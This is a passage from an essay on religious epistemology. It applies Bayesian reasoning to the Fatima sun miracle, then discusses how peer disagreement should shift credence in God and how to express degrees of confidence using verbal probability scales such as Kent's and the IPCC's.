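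The theory explains the timing better. Alexander guesses that suitable clouds appear once every few days or weeks, and that people seldom notice because nobody stares at the sun for ten seconds without a reason. If such clouds appear on one day in ten, the timing at Fatima was a one-in-ten coincidence, or a less likely one if the clouds had to arrive around noon. According to *Fatima*, an article on a Catholic website, the priest and physicist Stanley Jaki held that the event was natural and that only its timing was miraculous. On the one-in-ten figure, the timing is evidence for a miracle with a Bayes factor of at most 10.

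A natural explanation can have gaps and still be the most probable one. The gaps in this theory lower its probability more than they lower the probability that some natural explanation is right, because the similar reports from Heroldsbach, Lubbock and Bangkok support any theory that places the cause in the people watching.

### The 501st witness

Before the trip, Alexander had told his wife that if he saw the sun change colour and whirl like a top on a normal day, he would have to become a Catholic. She disagreed, because he had already read the accounts of about 500 people who said they had seen exactly that, so either those accounts should have converted him or one more sighting should make no difference.

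He answered that he did not know how suggestible those 500 people were, but he knew how suggestible he was. He had once gone on stage at a hypnotist's show, where everyone else spun in circles or honked like geese while he stood feeling awkward. Even hallucinogenic drugs had never made him see things.

Which of them is right depends on what he was unsure about. Suppose a sceptic considers three explanations of the 500 accounts: a miracle, an illusion that makes people see what they describe, and exaggeration by people who saw only glare. He gives himself a 50% chance of clearly seeing the sun spin on a visit if the cause is a miracle or an illusion, and a 1% chance if the others were exaggerating. He then visits and clearly sees the sun spin.

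| Explanation of the accounts | Before his visit | After he sees it |
|---|---|---|
| Miracle | 1% | 2.4% |
| Illusion | 39% | 95% |
| Exaggeration | 60% | 3% |

His confidence that the witnesses describe their experience accurately has risen from 40% to 97%. But he has learned nothing about the cause, because the illusion was 39 times as probable as a miracle before he looked and still is. Even if he saw the same thing every evening for a year, his credence in a miracle could not rise above 1 in 40, or 2.5%.

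So the argument about the 501st witness is sound for anyone who already accepts that the 500 saw what they say they saw. Alexander largely accepted this, since he had decided that most of them were not lying. A reader who suspects that pilgrims are exaggerating some glare would learn much more from the trip.

Alexander's reply has some force too. Suppose the sceptic splits the 39% for illusion into 30% for suggestion and 9% for an effect in the eye that anyone would experience, and is so resistant to suggestion that it would give him only a 1% chance of seeing the sun spin. Seeing it spin would now raise his credence in a miracle to about 8%, because it would count against suggestion as well as exaggeration. But it would also raise his credence in an effect in the eye to about 76%, since resistance to suggestion does not protect him from afterimages.

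Looking at the same sun from the same field again would not help him tell a miracle from an illusion. Alexander got a better test at home in California a week or two after the trip. Just before a rainstorm, he noticed similar clouds and called his wife outside, and she saw the whole thing again. The couple's theory predicts this, while nobody would expect it from a miracle at a shrine, though a believer could answer that pilgrims sometimes continue to see the miracle after they return home.

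Sceptics tried another test at Conyers, Georgia, where people also gathered to see visions of Mary. A comment on Astral Codex Ten quotes an account in which more than 200 people looked at the sun through a telescope with a protective filter, and none of them saw anything unusual. A filter removes the glare that causes afterimages but would not hide a sun that was really moving. The result would be stronger evidence if people without the filter were seeing the sun spin at the same time.

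### Looking and seeing nothing

Alexander stood next to his wife, looked at the same sun and saw almost nothing. How much should that count against her report?

His seeing little barely counts against her honesty. Suppose he was 99% sure beforehand that she was not pretending. If she really saw the sun spin, there was perhaps a 50% chance that he would see little, and if she was pretending, he was certain to see little. His odds that she was honest fall from 99 to 1 to about 50 to 1, so he should still be 98% sure.

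If a woman sees the sun dim and pulse but the man beside her does not, his failure to see it counts heavily against the idea that the sun itself changed. If the sun had changed, the chance that he would miss it might be 1%. If the cause was in her eyes, the chance was about 50%. His seeing nothing therefore divides the odds that the sun changed, rather than her eyes, by 50. People who see nothing often wrongly conclude that their neighbour is making it up.

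In Lubbock, 61 of the 247 people who gave statements did not report a spinning sun. If they were looking at the sky, that is very hard to reconcile with the sun really spinning. At Fatima, the people who saw nothing are too few, and their accounts survived too haphazardly, to support much of a conclusion. A handful of people in Lisbon and other distant places also said they saw the miracle. Alexander argues that if there had been something to see from Lisbon, the whole city would have seen it, whereas an illusion would affect only the few who happened to stare at the sun.

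A believer can avoid all this by saying that God shows the miracle only to some people. Then the fact that others see nothing is not evidence against the miracle, because a selective miracle and an illusion would both leave some people out. But for the same reason, reports from those who do see it are no longer evidence of anything outside themselves. Muse cannot use this defence at Fatima, because his theory is that God put a real light in the sky.

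Failing to see something is also weaker evidence when the person rarely sees such things. If Alexander is as resistant as he says, he may have had only a 10% chance of sharing an illusion with his wife. In that case, seeing nothing lowers his confidence in her honesty only from 99% to 98.9%. As his reply to her implies, the same resistance would make it stronger evidence if he did see something.

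The same goes for someone who has prayed for years and never sensed God. His experience gives him very little evidence about whether Ruth felt a presence in her kitchen. Whether it is evidence about God depends, as it did for the monk, on how likely God would be to answer him.

### Trusting oneself and trusting others

Alexander felt that seeing the miracle himself had to count for more than adding another witness to the list. Philosophers disagree about whether a person may give an experience or an opinion extra weight simply because it is theirs.

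Richard Foley argues, much as Alston does about the senses, that everyone has to begin with some unproved trust in their own mind. If I trust myself without proof, he argues, I should also give some trust to a stranger, even if I know nothing about her record, because other people's minds work much like mine and I took many of my opinions from them. But if a stranger contradicts an opinion I already hold, Foley thinks her word no longer gives me a reason to change my mind, unless I have grounds to think she is better placed to know.

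Linda Zagzebski denies that an opinion gains any credibility from being mine. I trust my own faculties because I am trying to get at the truth and think I am fairly good at it. But I find that plenty of other people are trying just as hard and are just as good at it, so it would be inconsistent to count these qualities in my favour and ignore them in others. She does accept that each person has to settle conflicts by their own careful reflection, since nobody has any other way to do it, but that reflection can lead me to decide that someone else is more likely to be right.

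Zagzebski seems to be right about the principle. Alexander's reason for trusting his own eyes was his record of not being taken in, and such a record would be just as good a reason to trust someone else's. If a stranger had stood unmoved on the same stage and then seen the sun spin at Medjugorje, Alexander should give her sighting the same weight as his own, provided he was as sure of her story as of his.

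That last condition largely explains why Foley's view is appealing. A person usually knows more about their own experience. Alexander would know that he wasn't lying, that he had slept and was sober, and how far what he saw went beyond ordinary glare. He could only guess at these things about the 500. This knowledge is a good reason to rely more on his own account of what he saw, but it gives him no special insight into what caused it.

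The two views lead to different conclusions when nobody has an advantage of that sort. Suppose a pilgrim in Bangkok and another at Fatima each see the sun spin, and each is sure that it confirms their own religion. Foley's rule would let each dismiss the other, and at least one of them would be wrong. On Zagzebski's view, each would have to ask why the other's equally sincere conviction counts for less, and could not answer merely that it is someone else's.

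Knowing oneself can also be a reason to trust one's experience less. As a child, Alexander's wife lay awake for hours every evening and experimented with her own mind. She now knows of many states in which a person can easily hallucinate a miracle, and says which miracles she has hallucinated in each. She saw the sun dim and pulse far more vividly than he did, but said only that it was pretty cool, as she did about some roof tiles on the way back to the hotel.

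## What disagreement should do to confidence

If two people read the same argument about God and one finishes 90% confident and the other 10%, each learns that a careful reader disagrees. Each then has to decide how much that disagreement matters.

Sometimes it is easy to tell how much a disagreement should lower someone's confidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a woman who remembers the family piano in the den, while her brother remembers it in the living room. She grew up in the same house, so her memory gives him a good reason to doubt his own. Christensen (2007), in *Epistemology of Disagreement*, describes cases where there is little reason to become less confident. If Christensen vividly remembers having bacon and eggs for breakfast, a friend who guesses that he had cereal lacks his evidence. A parent who thinks her child is the best violinist in the school has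 heard the same playing as Christensen, but parents are biased.

The hard case is disagreement with an epistemic peer, someone who has equal evidence and equal skill at judging it. In *Reflection and Disagreement*, Elga (2006) asks how to respond to disagreement with people we count as peers, whether or not they are, since we can be misled about how good someone's judgment is.

### The case for moving

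Five friends agree to split a restaurant bill evenly and add a 20% tip. Christensen does the sum in his head and gets $43 each, but one of the others gets $45. The two have done this many times, and when they disagreed, each was right equally often. Neither is tired or drunk, and neither feels more confident than usual. Christensen thinks he should now give the two answers roughly equal credence. The reasoning goes like this:

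1. Before I heard her answer, I had good reason to think that if we disagreed, she was as likely to be right as I was.
2. I may not mark her down just because she got a different answer, since that would assume that mine is correct.
3. Nothing else suggests that either of us is more likely to have slipped this time.
4. So we are equally likely to be right, and I should move about halfway towards her view.

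Philosophers call this the equal weight view, and they call views "conciliatory" if they hold that disagreement should substantially change one's confidence. The second step is the most disputed. *Disagreement, question-begging and epistemic self-criticism* (Christensen 2011) defends it as a requirement to judge the other person's credentials independently of one's own reasoning about the disputed question.

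Elga argues that rejecting equal weight leads to an absurdity. Suppose I give my own answer a 70% chance of being right whenever my friend and I disagree about arithmetic. After 100 disagreements, I should think I was right in about 70 of them and conclude that I am much better at arithmetic than she is, even though nobody has checked any of the answers.

Christensen uses an example to test whether two people who disagree can regard each other's opinions as equally reasonable and still keep their own. Two doctors have the same patient and the same records. One theory of the illness is simpler, and the other fits the data better. One doctor is 65% confident in the simpler theory, his colleague is 65% confident in the other, and the treatment that the simpler theory calls for is excruciating. If he thinks her way of weighing simplicity against fit is generally as accurate as his, he has no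 good reason to put the patient through that pain because of his own 65% confidence. If he thinks it is less accurate, he does not really regard her opinion as equally reasonable. Theists and atheists who disagree about how much simplicity should count are in a similar position.

### The case for standing firm

Kelly (2006), in *Epistemic Significance of Disagreement*, defends the opposite, "steadfast" view. He argues that once a person has thoroughly examined the evidence and arguments, a peer's strong disagreement does not by itself make her opinion unreasonable. One way to set out the case is:

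1. How confident a person should be depends on how strongly the evidence supports the claim.
2. A peer's opinion shows how she read the evidence, but it does not change what that evidence supports.
3. If two peers disagree, at least one of them has misread the evidence.
4. So whoever read it correctly may stay put, and whoever misread it should move.

The restaurant case is a problem for this argument. If $43 is correct, the bill and arithmetic fully support it, so by this argument Christensen could ignore his friend's answer. But he can't tell from his own reasoning alone whether he got it right. Though her answer doesn't change the bill, it is evidence about whether he did.

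Kelly (2010), in *Peer disagreement and higher‐order evidence*, offers a more moderate position, the Total Evidence View, on which both the original evidence and peers' opinions count. He objects that equal weight would let people make unreasonable beliefs reasonable just by averaging them. Suppose the evidence supports only a 20% credence that a relic is genuine. If two careless believers, at 80% and 90%, split the difference and settle on 85%, their credence is still far too high. A defender of equal weight can answer that splitting the difference was the right response to the disagreement and was not meant to correct their earlier mistakes.

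Kelly is right that the original evidence still matters. But a person can use that evidence only as she interprets it, and a peer's disagreement is a reason to distrust her interpretation. Even Kelly illustrates the appeal of giving both opinions equal weight, with an example of two spectators who disagree about which horse won a race. In that case, suspending judgment until more evidence arrives seems sensible.

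Another worry is that conciliation leaves nobody with any convictions, because intelligent friends disagree about nearly everything interesting. Elga calls this "spinelessness" and argues that the equal weight view does not lead to it. One reason might be that people on opposite sides of a large question seldom count each other as peers. A theist and an atheist usually also disagree about souls, miracles and the basis of morality, so each thinks the other has a poor record on closely related subjects. This lets both keep their convictions, but if those subjects are part of the same dispute, neither person can use them to judge the other independently, and there may be little left to judge by.

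### Two ways to meet in the middle

Suppose Maria is 99% confident that God exists, and Tom, whom she counts as a peer, is at 50%. The plain average of their credences is 74.5%, or about 75%. They could also average in log odds, the logarithms of the odds, which amounts to multiplying the odds and taking the square root:

combined odds = √(Maria's odds × Tom's odds) = √(99 × 1) ≈ 9.95

Odds of 9.95 to 1 are a probability of about 91%.

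The plain average makes sense if Maria thinks one of them has judged the evidence correctly and each is equally likely to be the one who did. There is then a 50% chance that she should be 99% confident and a 50% chance that she should be 50% confident. Averaging in log odds makes more sense if both have probably misjudged the strength of the evidence, and each is equally likely to have overestimated or underestimated the odds by any given factor.

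| One person's credence | The other's | Plain average | Average in log odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1% | 50% | 50% |
| 99% | 50% | 74.5% | 91% |
| 50% | 1% | 25.5% | 9% |
| 90% | 30% | 60% | 66% |
| 99.9999% | 50% | 75% | 99.9% |

An advantage of averaging log odds is that people get the same result whether they average before or after they see new evidence. Suppose Maria and Tom learn something three times as probable if there is no God as if there is one. If they take the plain average first, the new evidence lowers it from 74.5% to 49%. If they update first, Maria goes to 97% and Tom to 25%, and their plain average is 61%. With log odds, they end up at 77% either way.

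Averaging log odds has the disadvantage of giving extreme opinions a great deal of influence. If Maria were exactly 100% confident, no number of doubters could bring the average down. Since people who give extreme odds are often wrong, it seems sensible to correct for overconfidence before averaging. If Maria's 99% judgments on disputed questions come true only 85% of the time, her 99% should be counted as 85%. The plain average with Tom is then 67.5% and the log-odds average is 70%, so the choice of method hardly matters.

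Neither average works when people have different evidence. Suppose two people start at 50%, find independent pieces of evidence, and each reach 80%. Each piece has a Bayes factor of 4, so together they give odds of 16 to 1, or 94%, whereas any average of 80% and 80% is 80%. Elga imagines a weather forecaster who puts the chance of rain at 5% because she does not know that he has been seeding the clouds. He should not average his credence with hers. If he trusts her judgment completely, he should adopt the probability she would give if she knew about the seeding.

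Averaging can also count the same opinion twice. Suppose Ann is at 80% and Ben at 40%, and Ben moves to 60% after talking to her. Carl, who is at 40%, hears their current figures and averages them with his own to get 60%. The three original opinions average 53%. Carl's result is higher because Ann's opinion influenced it both directly and through Ben. People can avoid this by reporting how confident they were before they heard from anyone else.

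### What philosophers think about God

On the equal weight view, a person with 99 peers should give her own opinion only a hundredth of the total weight. Elga mentions the objection that she might as well poll her peers instead of thinking the question through herself.

*The 2020 PhilPapers Survey*, by Bourget and Chalmers, summarises the answers of 1,785 English-speaking philosophers, fewer than a quarter of those invited. According to PhilPapers' *Survey Results*, 1,770 of them answered the question about God, of whom 67% accepted or leaned towards atheism and 19% accepted or leaned towards theism.

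Specialists in the philosophy of religion answered differently from other philosophers. Reflections on What Matters' *Does It Matter What Philosophers Think?* reports that 69.5% of the specialists accepted or leaned towards theism. Among those who chose either theism or atheism, 78% of the specialists chose theism, compared with 17% of other philosophers. The specialists were also more likely to explain fine-tuning by design (74% against 13%).

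The blog What's Wrong with the World (2009) gave two explanations for a similar gap in an earlier survey. Atheists may say that people who already believed in God have flooded into the field, while theists may say that the people who know the arguments best find them convincing. Ordinarily it makes sense to defer to specialists. But LSE's *Are Philosophers Absurd?* (2026) describes a paper by Lewis Ross, who notes that philosophers are notoriously sceptical about deferring to one another, even though they have divided their work into ever smaller specialities.

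### Expertise or choice of field

De Cruz (2018), in *Religious beliefs and philosophical views*, asked 139 philosophers of religion how they came to the subject. 85 were theists (80 of them Christians), 25 were atheists and 8 were agnostics. About 44% said their religious upbringing or identity had drawn them to the field. Only 11 of the 85 theists had once been atheists or agnostics, so most of the theists did not get their belief from studying the arguments.

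De Cruz found that 12 of the 33 atheists and agnostics were former believers, a larger share than the 11 former non-believers among the 85 theists. This difference doesn't show that studying the arguments favours atheism, because far more people started out as believers, so there were more of them to lose their faith. If we assume that everyone else had always held their current view, about 14% of those who started as believers (12 of 86) changed their view, compared with about 34% of those who started as non-believers (11 of 32).

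| Starting point | Number | Changed sides |
|---|---|---|
| Believers | 86 | 12 (14%) |
| Atheists and agnostics | 32 | 11 (34%) |

On these figures, non-believers were more likely to change sides, but that does not show that the arguments for God are good. An atheist who comes to believe in God has a new reason to specialise in the subject, while one who remains an atheist may find it a waste of time and study something else. The numbers are also small, and people may simplify their past beliefs when they describe them.

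Self-selection affects the rest of philosophy too. Reflections on What Matters argues that if students see philosophy as hostile to religion, religious students will tend to leave, and the profession will become more atheist whatever the merits of the arguments. The essay gives no figures for how many leave for this reason, but we should apply the same standard to philosophers of religion and other philosophers. De Cruz also cites studies in which theist philosophers rated arguments for God more highly and atheist philosophers those against, so expertise evidently does not remove the influence of existing beliefs.

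The survey is therefore weak evidence either way. If about 70% of specialists would be theists whether or not the arguments were any good, learning that they are theists should not change anyone's credence. A better study would record students' credences before they took a course on the arguments and again some years later, and would also follow those who left the subject. Still, the gap is evidence against the claim that no well-informed person could be a theist, and against the same claim about atheists.

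### Common consent

Philosophers are a tiny minority, and several billion other people believe in a god of some kind. The argument from common consent treats this as evidence:

1. People in nearly every society have believed in a god.
2. If very many people believe something, the best explanation is usually that it is true.
3. So there is probably a god.

In *Should atheists be worried about modal Calvinist epistemology?*, Chan and Standefer (2025) quote the sixteenth-century Protestant reformer John Calvin, who wrote that no nation, city or even household had ever been without religion. He took this as a sign that a sense of God is "inscribed on every heart". Some households now have no religion, but the argument might still work with "most" in place of "every".

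Large numbers would be powerful evidence if people made up their minds independently. Suppose each of 1,000 people has only a 51% chance of judging correctly whether there is a god, and 600 say yes and 400 say no. The 400 on each side cancel out, which leaves 200 extra votes for yes, so the Bayes factor is

(0.51 / 0.49)^200 ≈ 3,000

Now suppose that the 1,000 people simply inherited their opinions from five ancestors, three believers and two nonbelievers. Only the ancestors' five opinions count as independent evidence. Among them, believers outnumber nonbelievers by one, so the Bayes factor is 0.51/0.49, or about 1.04.

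Real people fall somewhere in between, because some reconsider what their parents taught them. But upbringing strongly influences what people believe. The Muslim philosopher al-Ghazālī, whom De Cruz quotes, noticed around 1100 that Christian children grew up to be Christians, Jewish children to be Jews and Muslim children to be Muslims. The number of believers therefore depends heavily on past conquests, missions and birth rates, which makes it a poor guide to whether their beliefs are true. The same applies to the number of atheists in a country where most parents are atheists.

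A belief that comes from someone's upbringing can still be true. De Cruz favours Katia Vavova's principle that learning where a belief came from should lower people's confidence only if it gives them a good independent reason to think they are mistaken. Unlike someone who learned multiplication tables from their parents, someone who learned a creed from them may well have such a reason, because parents elsewhere pass on incompatible creeds in much the same way.

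The part of the argument that still holds is that people in societies with little contact with one another have repeatedly come to believe in gods or spirits. Shared upbringing cannot explain this, so people probably have some tendency towards such beliefs. But that tendency need not be a sense of the divine. Draper's doubts about a sense designed to detect one God apply here too, since many of these societies believed in many gods with limited powers.

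### Reasons to discount the other side

People who want to stand firm can deny that their opponents are peers. Syndicate's *Symposium Introduction* warns that steadfast views often rely on private evidence, or on the claim that everyone on the other side is misled.

The philosopher Peter van Inwagen, a Christian, has suggested that he may have an insight into some philosophical questions that he cannot put into words and that equally able opponents lack. This is possible, since people sometimes see that a proof works before they can explain why. But van Inwagen's opponents can say the same, and an atheist may feel that she sees that the world has no creator. If people on both sides feel such an insight equally often, the feeling has a Bayes factor of 1. It would be better evidence if people who had it about other questions later turned out to be right more often than their rivals.

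Calvin and Plantinga explain unbelief as a malfunction of an inborn sense of the divine. As Chan and Standefer describe their view, unbelievers are resisting or ignoring this sense because of sin. Karl Marx and Sigmund Freud instead tried to explain belief. Marx called religion the opium of the people, and Freud thought believers mistake their wishes for reality.

Plantinga argues that nobody can decide which side is malfunctioning without deciding whether God exists. He accepts that if Christianity were false, Freud might be right. This is a good answer to someone who offers Freud's theory as a reason to reject Christianity, but it also means that Plantinga's theory is no reason to dismiss atheists. Suppose a woman thinks there is an 80% chance that unbelievers are malfunctioning if God exists, and an 80% chance that believers are deluded if he doesn't.

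| Her credence in God | Unbelievers are malfunctioning | Believers are deluded |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 72% | 8% |
| 50% | 40% | 40% |
| 10% | 8% | 72% |

Her opinion of her opponents merely follows from what she already thought about God, so if she used it to become more confident, she would be counting her view of God twice.

Evidence that believers or unbelievers make more mistakes about matters everyone can check could break the tie, because it would be a reason to trust that side less. The theory that unbelievers want an excuse to escape God doesn't seem to fit one of De Cruz's respondents, who had been a committed Christian as a child and said that losing her faith was such a shock that she felt somewhat suicidal. Nor does the theory that people believe because they need comfort seem to fit a man who started out as an atheist. He said that he studied a great many arguments, came to lean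 towards belief and still tries to test his reasons against other people's. No case can support either theory if its defenders explain away every counterexample, for instance by saying that these two people were deceiving themselves.

Plantinga's theory also makes theism vulnerable to the argument from divine hiddenness. Chan and Standefer note that the theory and the argument rely on much the same premise, that God would make belief compelling to every rational person. Someone who uses this premise to dismiss atheists therefore needs a reason, other than their atheism, to think them irrational.

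Not every opinion deserves respect. Elga says that if his trusted forecaster became confident that it would rain eggplants, he would conclude that she had gone mad. He can conclude this because eggplant rain was wildly improbable before she spoke and hardly any competent forecaster would predict it. Theists and atheists are both well represented among people who know the arguments, so neither side can treat the other's conclusion as a sign of madness.

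### Does conciliation defeat itself?

Philosophers also disagree about the equal weight view itself. Weatherson (2013) points out in *Disagreements, Philosophical and Otherwise* that anyone who believes the view must therefore become less confident of it. A woman who is 90% confident in it and meets a peer who is 10% confident should drop to 50%. She then no longer seems to have good grounds for changing her confidence when someone disagrees with her about God.

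Christensen largely accepts this. In an interview with 3:16 AM, he said he was significantly less confident in conciliation than he would be if all the excellent epistemologists agreed with it, and joked that he was probably still a bit more confident than the view allows. The objection does not refute conciliation, because a claim can be true even when nobody has the right to be sure of it.

Defenders of conciliation can also exempt their rule from itself. A consumer magazine that ranks consumer magazines cannot sensibly recommend a rival's advice over its own, and perhaps the same goes for any basic rule of reasoning. But defenders of steadfastness could exempt their rule in the same way, so the exemption makes conciliation consistent without showing that it is right.

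In *A Vindication of the Equal-Weight View*, Bogardus answers the objection by distinguishing between knowledge based on reports and knowledge by direct acquaintance. He argues that someone who directly sees that the equal-weight view is correct need not give way to people who report that it is wrong. This answer has the same difficulty as van Inwagen's insight, because Kelly could say that he directly sees the opposite.

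The objection matters less in practice than it seems to. Suppose Maria is only 50% sure that she should split the difference with Tom, and otherwise thinks she may stay at 99%. If she weights the two answers by her confidence in them, she gets

(0.5 × 74.5%) + (0.5 × 99%) ≈ 87%

This treats a dispute about how to reason like a dispute about a fact, which some philosophers would reject. But if it is even roughly right, being unsure about conciliation does not let her go back to 99%. To do that, she would have to be almost certain that Tom's opinion should not lower her confidence at all, and she has peers who disagree about that too.

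## How to state a degree of confidence

Suppose a colleague asks Maria whether there is a God, and her credence is 87%. She could say "yes", "I think so", "probably" or "about 87%", or change the subject, all with the same credence. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Assertion*, to assert something is to claim that it is the case. People do this partly to share information, so her colleague will form some idea of how far to rely on her answer. The way a person states a credence can therefore mislead others even if the credence is well calibrated.

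### Four things to say about an afterlife

Helen's credence in life after death is 5%. She might tell a friend any of these:

- "There is no afterlife."
- "I think there is no afterlife."
- "I put it at 5%."
- "Nobody can know."

If a woman tells a friend flatly that there is no afterlife, he may fairly ask how she knows, and he may repeat the claim to others on her authority. Adding "I think" weakens her commitment. She is still mistaken if there is an afterlife, but he can't complain that she vouched for the claim. He also can't tell from "I think" whether she is 60% or 99% confident.

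A woman who says "I put the chance of an afterlife at 5%" lets her friend know how likely she thinks it is. The existence of an afterlife would not prove her wrong, because a single event can refute only a probability of 0% or 100%, as *Communicating Uncertainty* in Issues in Science and Technology points out. But she is still committed to being 95% confident that there is no afterlife, and her friend can argue that her evidence supports 20%.

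"Nobody can know" needs its own argument, just as the same claim about God does, and it leaves out which way Helen leans, even though it sounds the most modest. If she means only that she can't prove her view, she can say so and add the 5%.

People can also reject a claim without asserting that it is false, as *assertion and rejection* argues. If a man says that a vision was a hallucination and his wife answers, "No, it may have been a dream," she has rejected his claim without saying that it wasn't a hallucination. When a preacher says that the dead will rise and Helen replies, "No, I don't accept that," she may likewise mean only that he has not convinced her. The preacher will probably take this as a denial, so if the difference matters to her, she should say which she means.

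### When flat denial misleads

We say "there are no fairies" without claiming that the probability of fairies is zero. An atheist may therefore object that "there is no God" is ordinary speech too, and that nobody should demand a percentage.

The objection is right about the language. Cromwell's rule applies to credences and doesn't dictate how to word a sentence. Someone who gives fairies a one-in-a-million chance of existing would be tiresome if she said "almost certainly" every time she denied that they exist, and people might think she had a real doubt. Even the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, lets its authors state a finding as plain fact if the evidence for it is overwhelming (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010, *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report*).

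Whether an atheist may speak of God in the same way depends on what a speaker owes her listeners. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge Norms* discusses one popular answer, the knowledge norm, on which people should assert only what they know. This would explain why "How do you know?" is a fair reply to a flat statement, why it is odd to say "It's raining, but I don't know whether it is," and why we hesitate to tell someone before a lottery draw that her ticket will lose, even if the chance is 99.9%. Under this norm, Helen should not flatly deny that there is an afterlife, and Maria should not flatly say that God exists, unless each knows that what she says is true.

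Mandelkern and Dorst (2022), in *Assertion Is Weak*, set the standard much lower. They think the basic rule is to say what you believe, and that belief takes only fairly modest confidence. By this rule, Helen and Maria may both speak without hedging. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Assertion* describes other accounts, on which the standard depends on the context, so a speaker sometimes needs knowledge and sometimes only a justified belief.

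Research may be a special case. In *Endorsement and Assertion*, Fleisher notes that scientists and philosophers commonly assert their theories even though there are good reasons to be sceptical of cutting-edge work. He argues that they are committed advocates of their theories, which is different from believing them. An atheist philosopher who says "There is no God" at a conference may be advocating a theory rather than stating a belief, and her colleagues will understand that.

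The accounts that depend on context seem closest to how people actually talk. They also suggest a practical test, which is whether the listener will think the speaker more confident, or better informed, than she is. Helen's old friends in a pub will hear "There is no afterlife" as her opinion, but a nine-year-old who asks her in class may well take it as settled fact. A hospital chaplain who is 80% confident that there is a heaven can mislead a dying man in the same way by telling him that he will see his wife again. If the man asks "Are you sure?", the chaplain gives a false answer to a sincere question by saying yes.

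An atheist who thinks God is about as improbable as fairies can therefore say "there is no God" without misrepresenting her confidence, and a believer who finds God as obvious as Australia can likewise say that God exists. Whether their evidence justifies that much confidence is a separate question. Someone who thinks there is a 5% or 10% chance that God exists can't use the comparison with fairies, because she thinks God is more probable than they are. Nearly everyone also agrees about fairies, and for much the same reasons, so a listener can fill in what the speaker leaves out, whereas he has to guess when the claim is about God.

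### What people hear in "unlikely"

Helen could avoid both flat denial and percentages by saying that an afterlife is "unlikely". Kucharski, in *There's a realistic possibility you'll read this*, describes an online quiz that asked people to give a number for each of 19 such phrases. Thimons (2026), in *Tidy Tuesday*, analysed the answers of 5,174 people. The table gives the median answer and the range of the middle 80% of answers. The last column gives the odds at the top of that range divided by the odds at the bottom.

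| Phrase | Median | Middle 80% of answers | Spread in odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 95% | 90–99% | 11 times |
| Likely | 75% | 60–85% | 4 times |
| Realistic possibility | 60% | 25–80% | 12 times |
| Might happen | 40% | 15–60% | 9 times |
| Unlikely | 20% | 5–30% | 8 times |
| Highly unlikely | 5% | 1–20% | 25 times |

Measured in percentage points, people disagreed most about "realistic possibility", which officially means 40 to 50% in the United Kingdom. Thimons concludes that language is most reliable near the extremes. That is less reassuring for religious claims, where the difference between 1% and 20% matters a great deal. Measured in odds, "highly unlikely" is the vaguest phrase in the table. If a sceptic calls life after death highly unlikely, one listener may take that to mean a 1% chance and another a 20% chance. The quiz-takers were volunteers, mostly native English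 speakers and highly educated, so the general public may disagree even more.

Patients seem to interpret the same probability word differently. In *Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health*, Andreadis, Chan and colleagues (2021) reviewed 33 studies of how lay people understand words for medical risks. "Unlikely" meant about 18% on average, but the averages of individual studies ranged from 13% to 27%, and individual answers ranged from 0% to 85%.

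"Possible" is worse. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic, 2026) describes a synthesis of 20 earlier studies in which one group of people read the word as close to 0% and the other read it as close to 50%. An atheist who says "It's possible that God exists" may think she has conceded almost nothing, while her listener takes her for an agnostic.

What a word means also depends on the subject. In *End user and forecaster interpretations of the European Avalanche Danger Scale*, 10 of 19 professional forecasters took "likely" to mean 50% or less when it described an avalanche, and one took it to mean 8 slopes in 100. Some forecasters may regard even a 10% chance of an avalanche as high. Similarly, a priest who says a cure was "quite likely" a miracle could mean that this cure was more likely than most to be a miracle.

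A good remedy is to put the number next to the word. Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, showed 924 people sentences from American intelligence reports and asked what range of probabilities the writers had in mind. With words alone, people's ranges overlapped with the official ranges by 32% on average. The overlap rose to 66% when the official range followed in brackets, as in "very unlikely (5–20%)", but only to 39% when people had a link to a table of definitions, which fewer than half of them clicked. "Unlikely" did worst of the four phrases tested. Helen would do better to say "unlikely, about 5%".

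### The scales of Kent and the IPCC

In 1951, the CIA analyst Sherman Kent's office warned that a Soviet-backed attack on Yugoslavia was a "serious possibility", and a State Department official asked him what odds that meant. Kent recalls in *Words of Estimative Probability* that he answered 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. This shocked the official, who had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds. Kent then asked the colleagues who had approved the wording what odds they had in mind, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

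He and a colleague, Max Foster, tried to assign a number to each of eleven expressions, then decided that their evidence could not support such fine distinctions and cut the list to five. The IPCC uses a similar list.

| Kent's term | Range | Nearest IPCC term | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 87–99% | Very likely | 90–100% |
| Probable | 63–87% | Likely | 66–100% |
| Chances about even | 40–60% | About as likely as not | 33–66% |
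| Probably not | 20–40% | Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Almost certainly not | 2–12% | Very unlikely | 0–10% |

Kent treated "we believe" as another way to say "probable", which means about 75%. If "I think there is no afterlife" has roughly the same force, Helen understates her 95% confidence when she says it. Kent also noticed that writers like to double their hedges. Taken literally, "we believe it is likely" would mean 75% of 75%, or about 56%, though hardly any writer means that.

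He kept the word "possible" for important matters on which nobody could give odds, and he wanted it used without "just" or "distinctly" in front of it. An agnostic with a very wide range of credences could use the word this way, but she would have to explain it each time because people understand "possible" so differently.

Kent's colleagues never adopted the scale as a fixed vocabulary. Some of them, whom he called the "poets", thought it gave language a false precision. The scale is also too coarse at the ends for religious claims. It has no term between 0% and 2%, where many atheists would put the probability that God exists and many believers would put the probability that God does not.

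The IPCC scale runs from "exceptionally unlikely" (0 to 1%) to "virtually certain" (99 to 100%), but its ranges overlap, so a probability of 99% also counts as "likely", which few readers would guess. More usefully, the IPCC keeps the quality of the evidence separate from the probability. Mastrandrea and colleagues ask authors to rate the evidence as limited, medium or robust, and the agreement among experts as low, medium or high. The level of confidence in a finding, from very low to very high, is based on both ratings and is not a probability. They also tell authors not to use "about as likely as not" to mean "we don't know".

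Readers can then distinguish the two people from earlier who were both at 50% on life after death. The newcomer would say "about as likely as not, on very little evidence", and the scholar "about as likely as not, on a lot of evidence that conflicts". The IPCC would be stricter with both. When evidence is limited and agreement is low, it asks its writers to report only that, without a probability. This makes sense for a panel that speaks for a whole field. But someone deciding whether to join a church has to act on some estimate, and a friend who asks for her view wants to hear it, so she should give the estimate and say how little evidence supports it.

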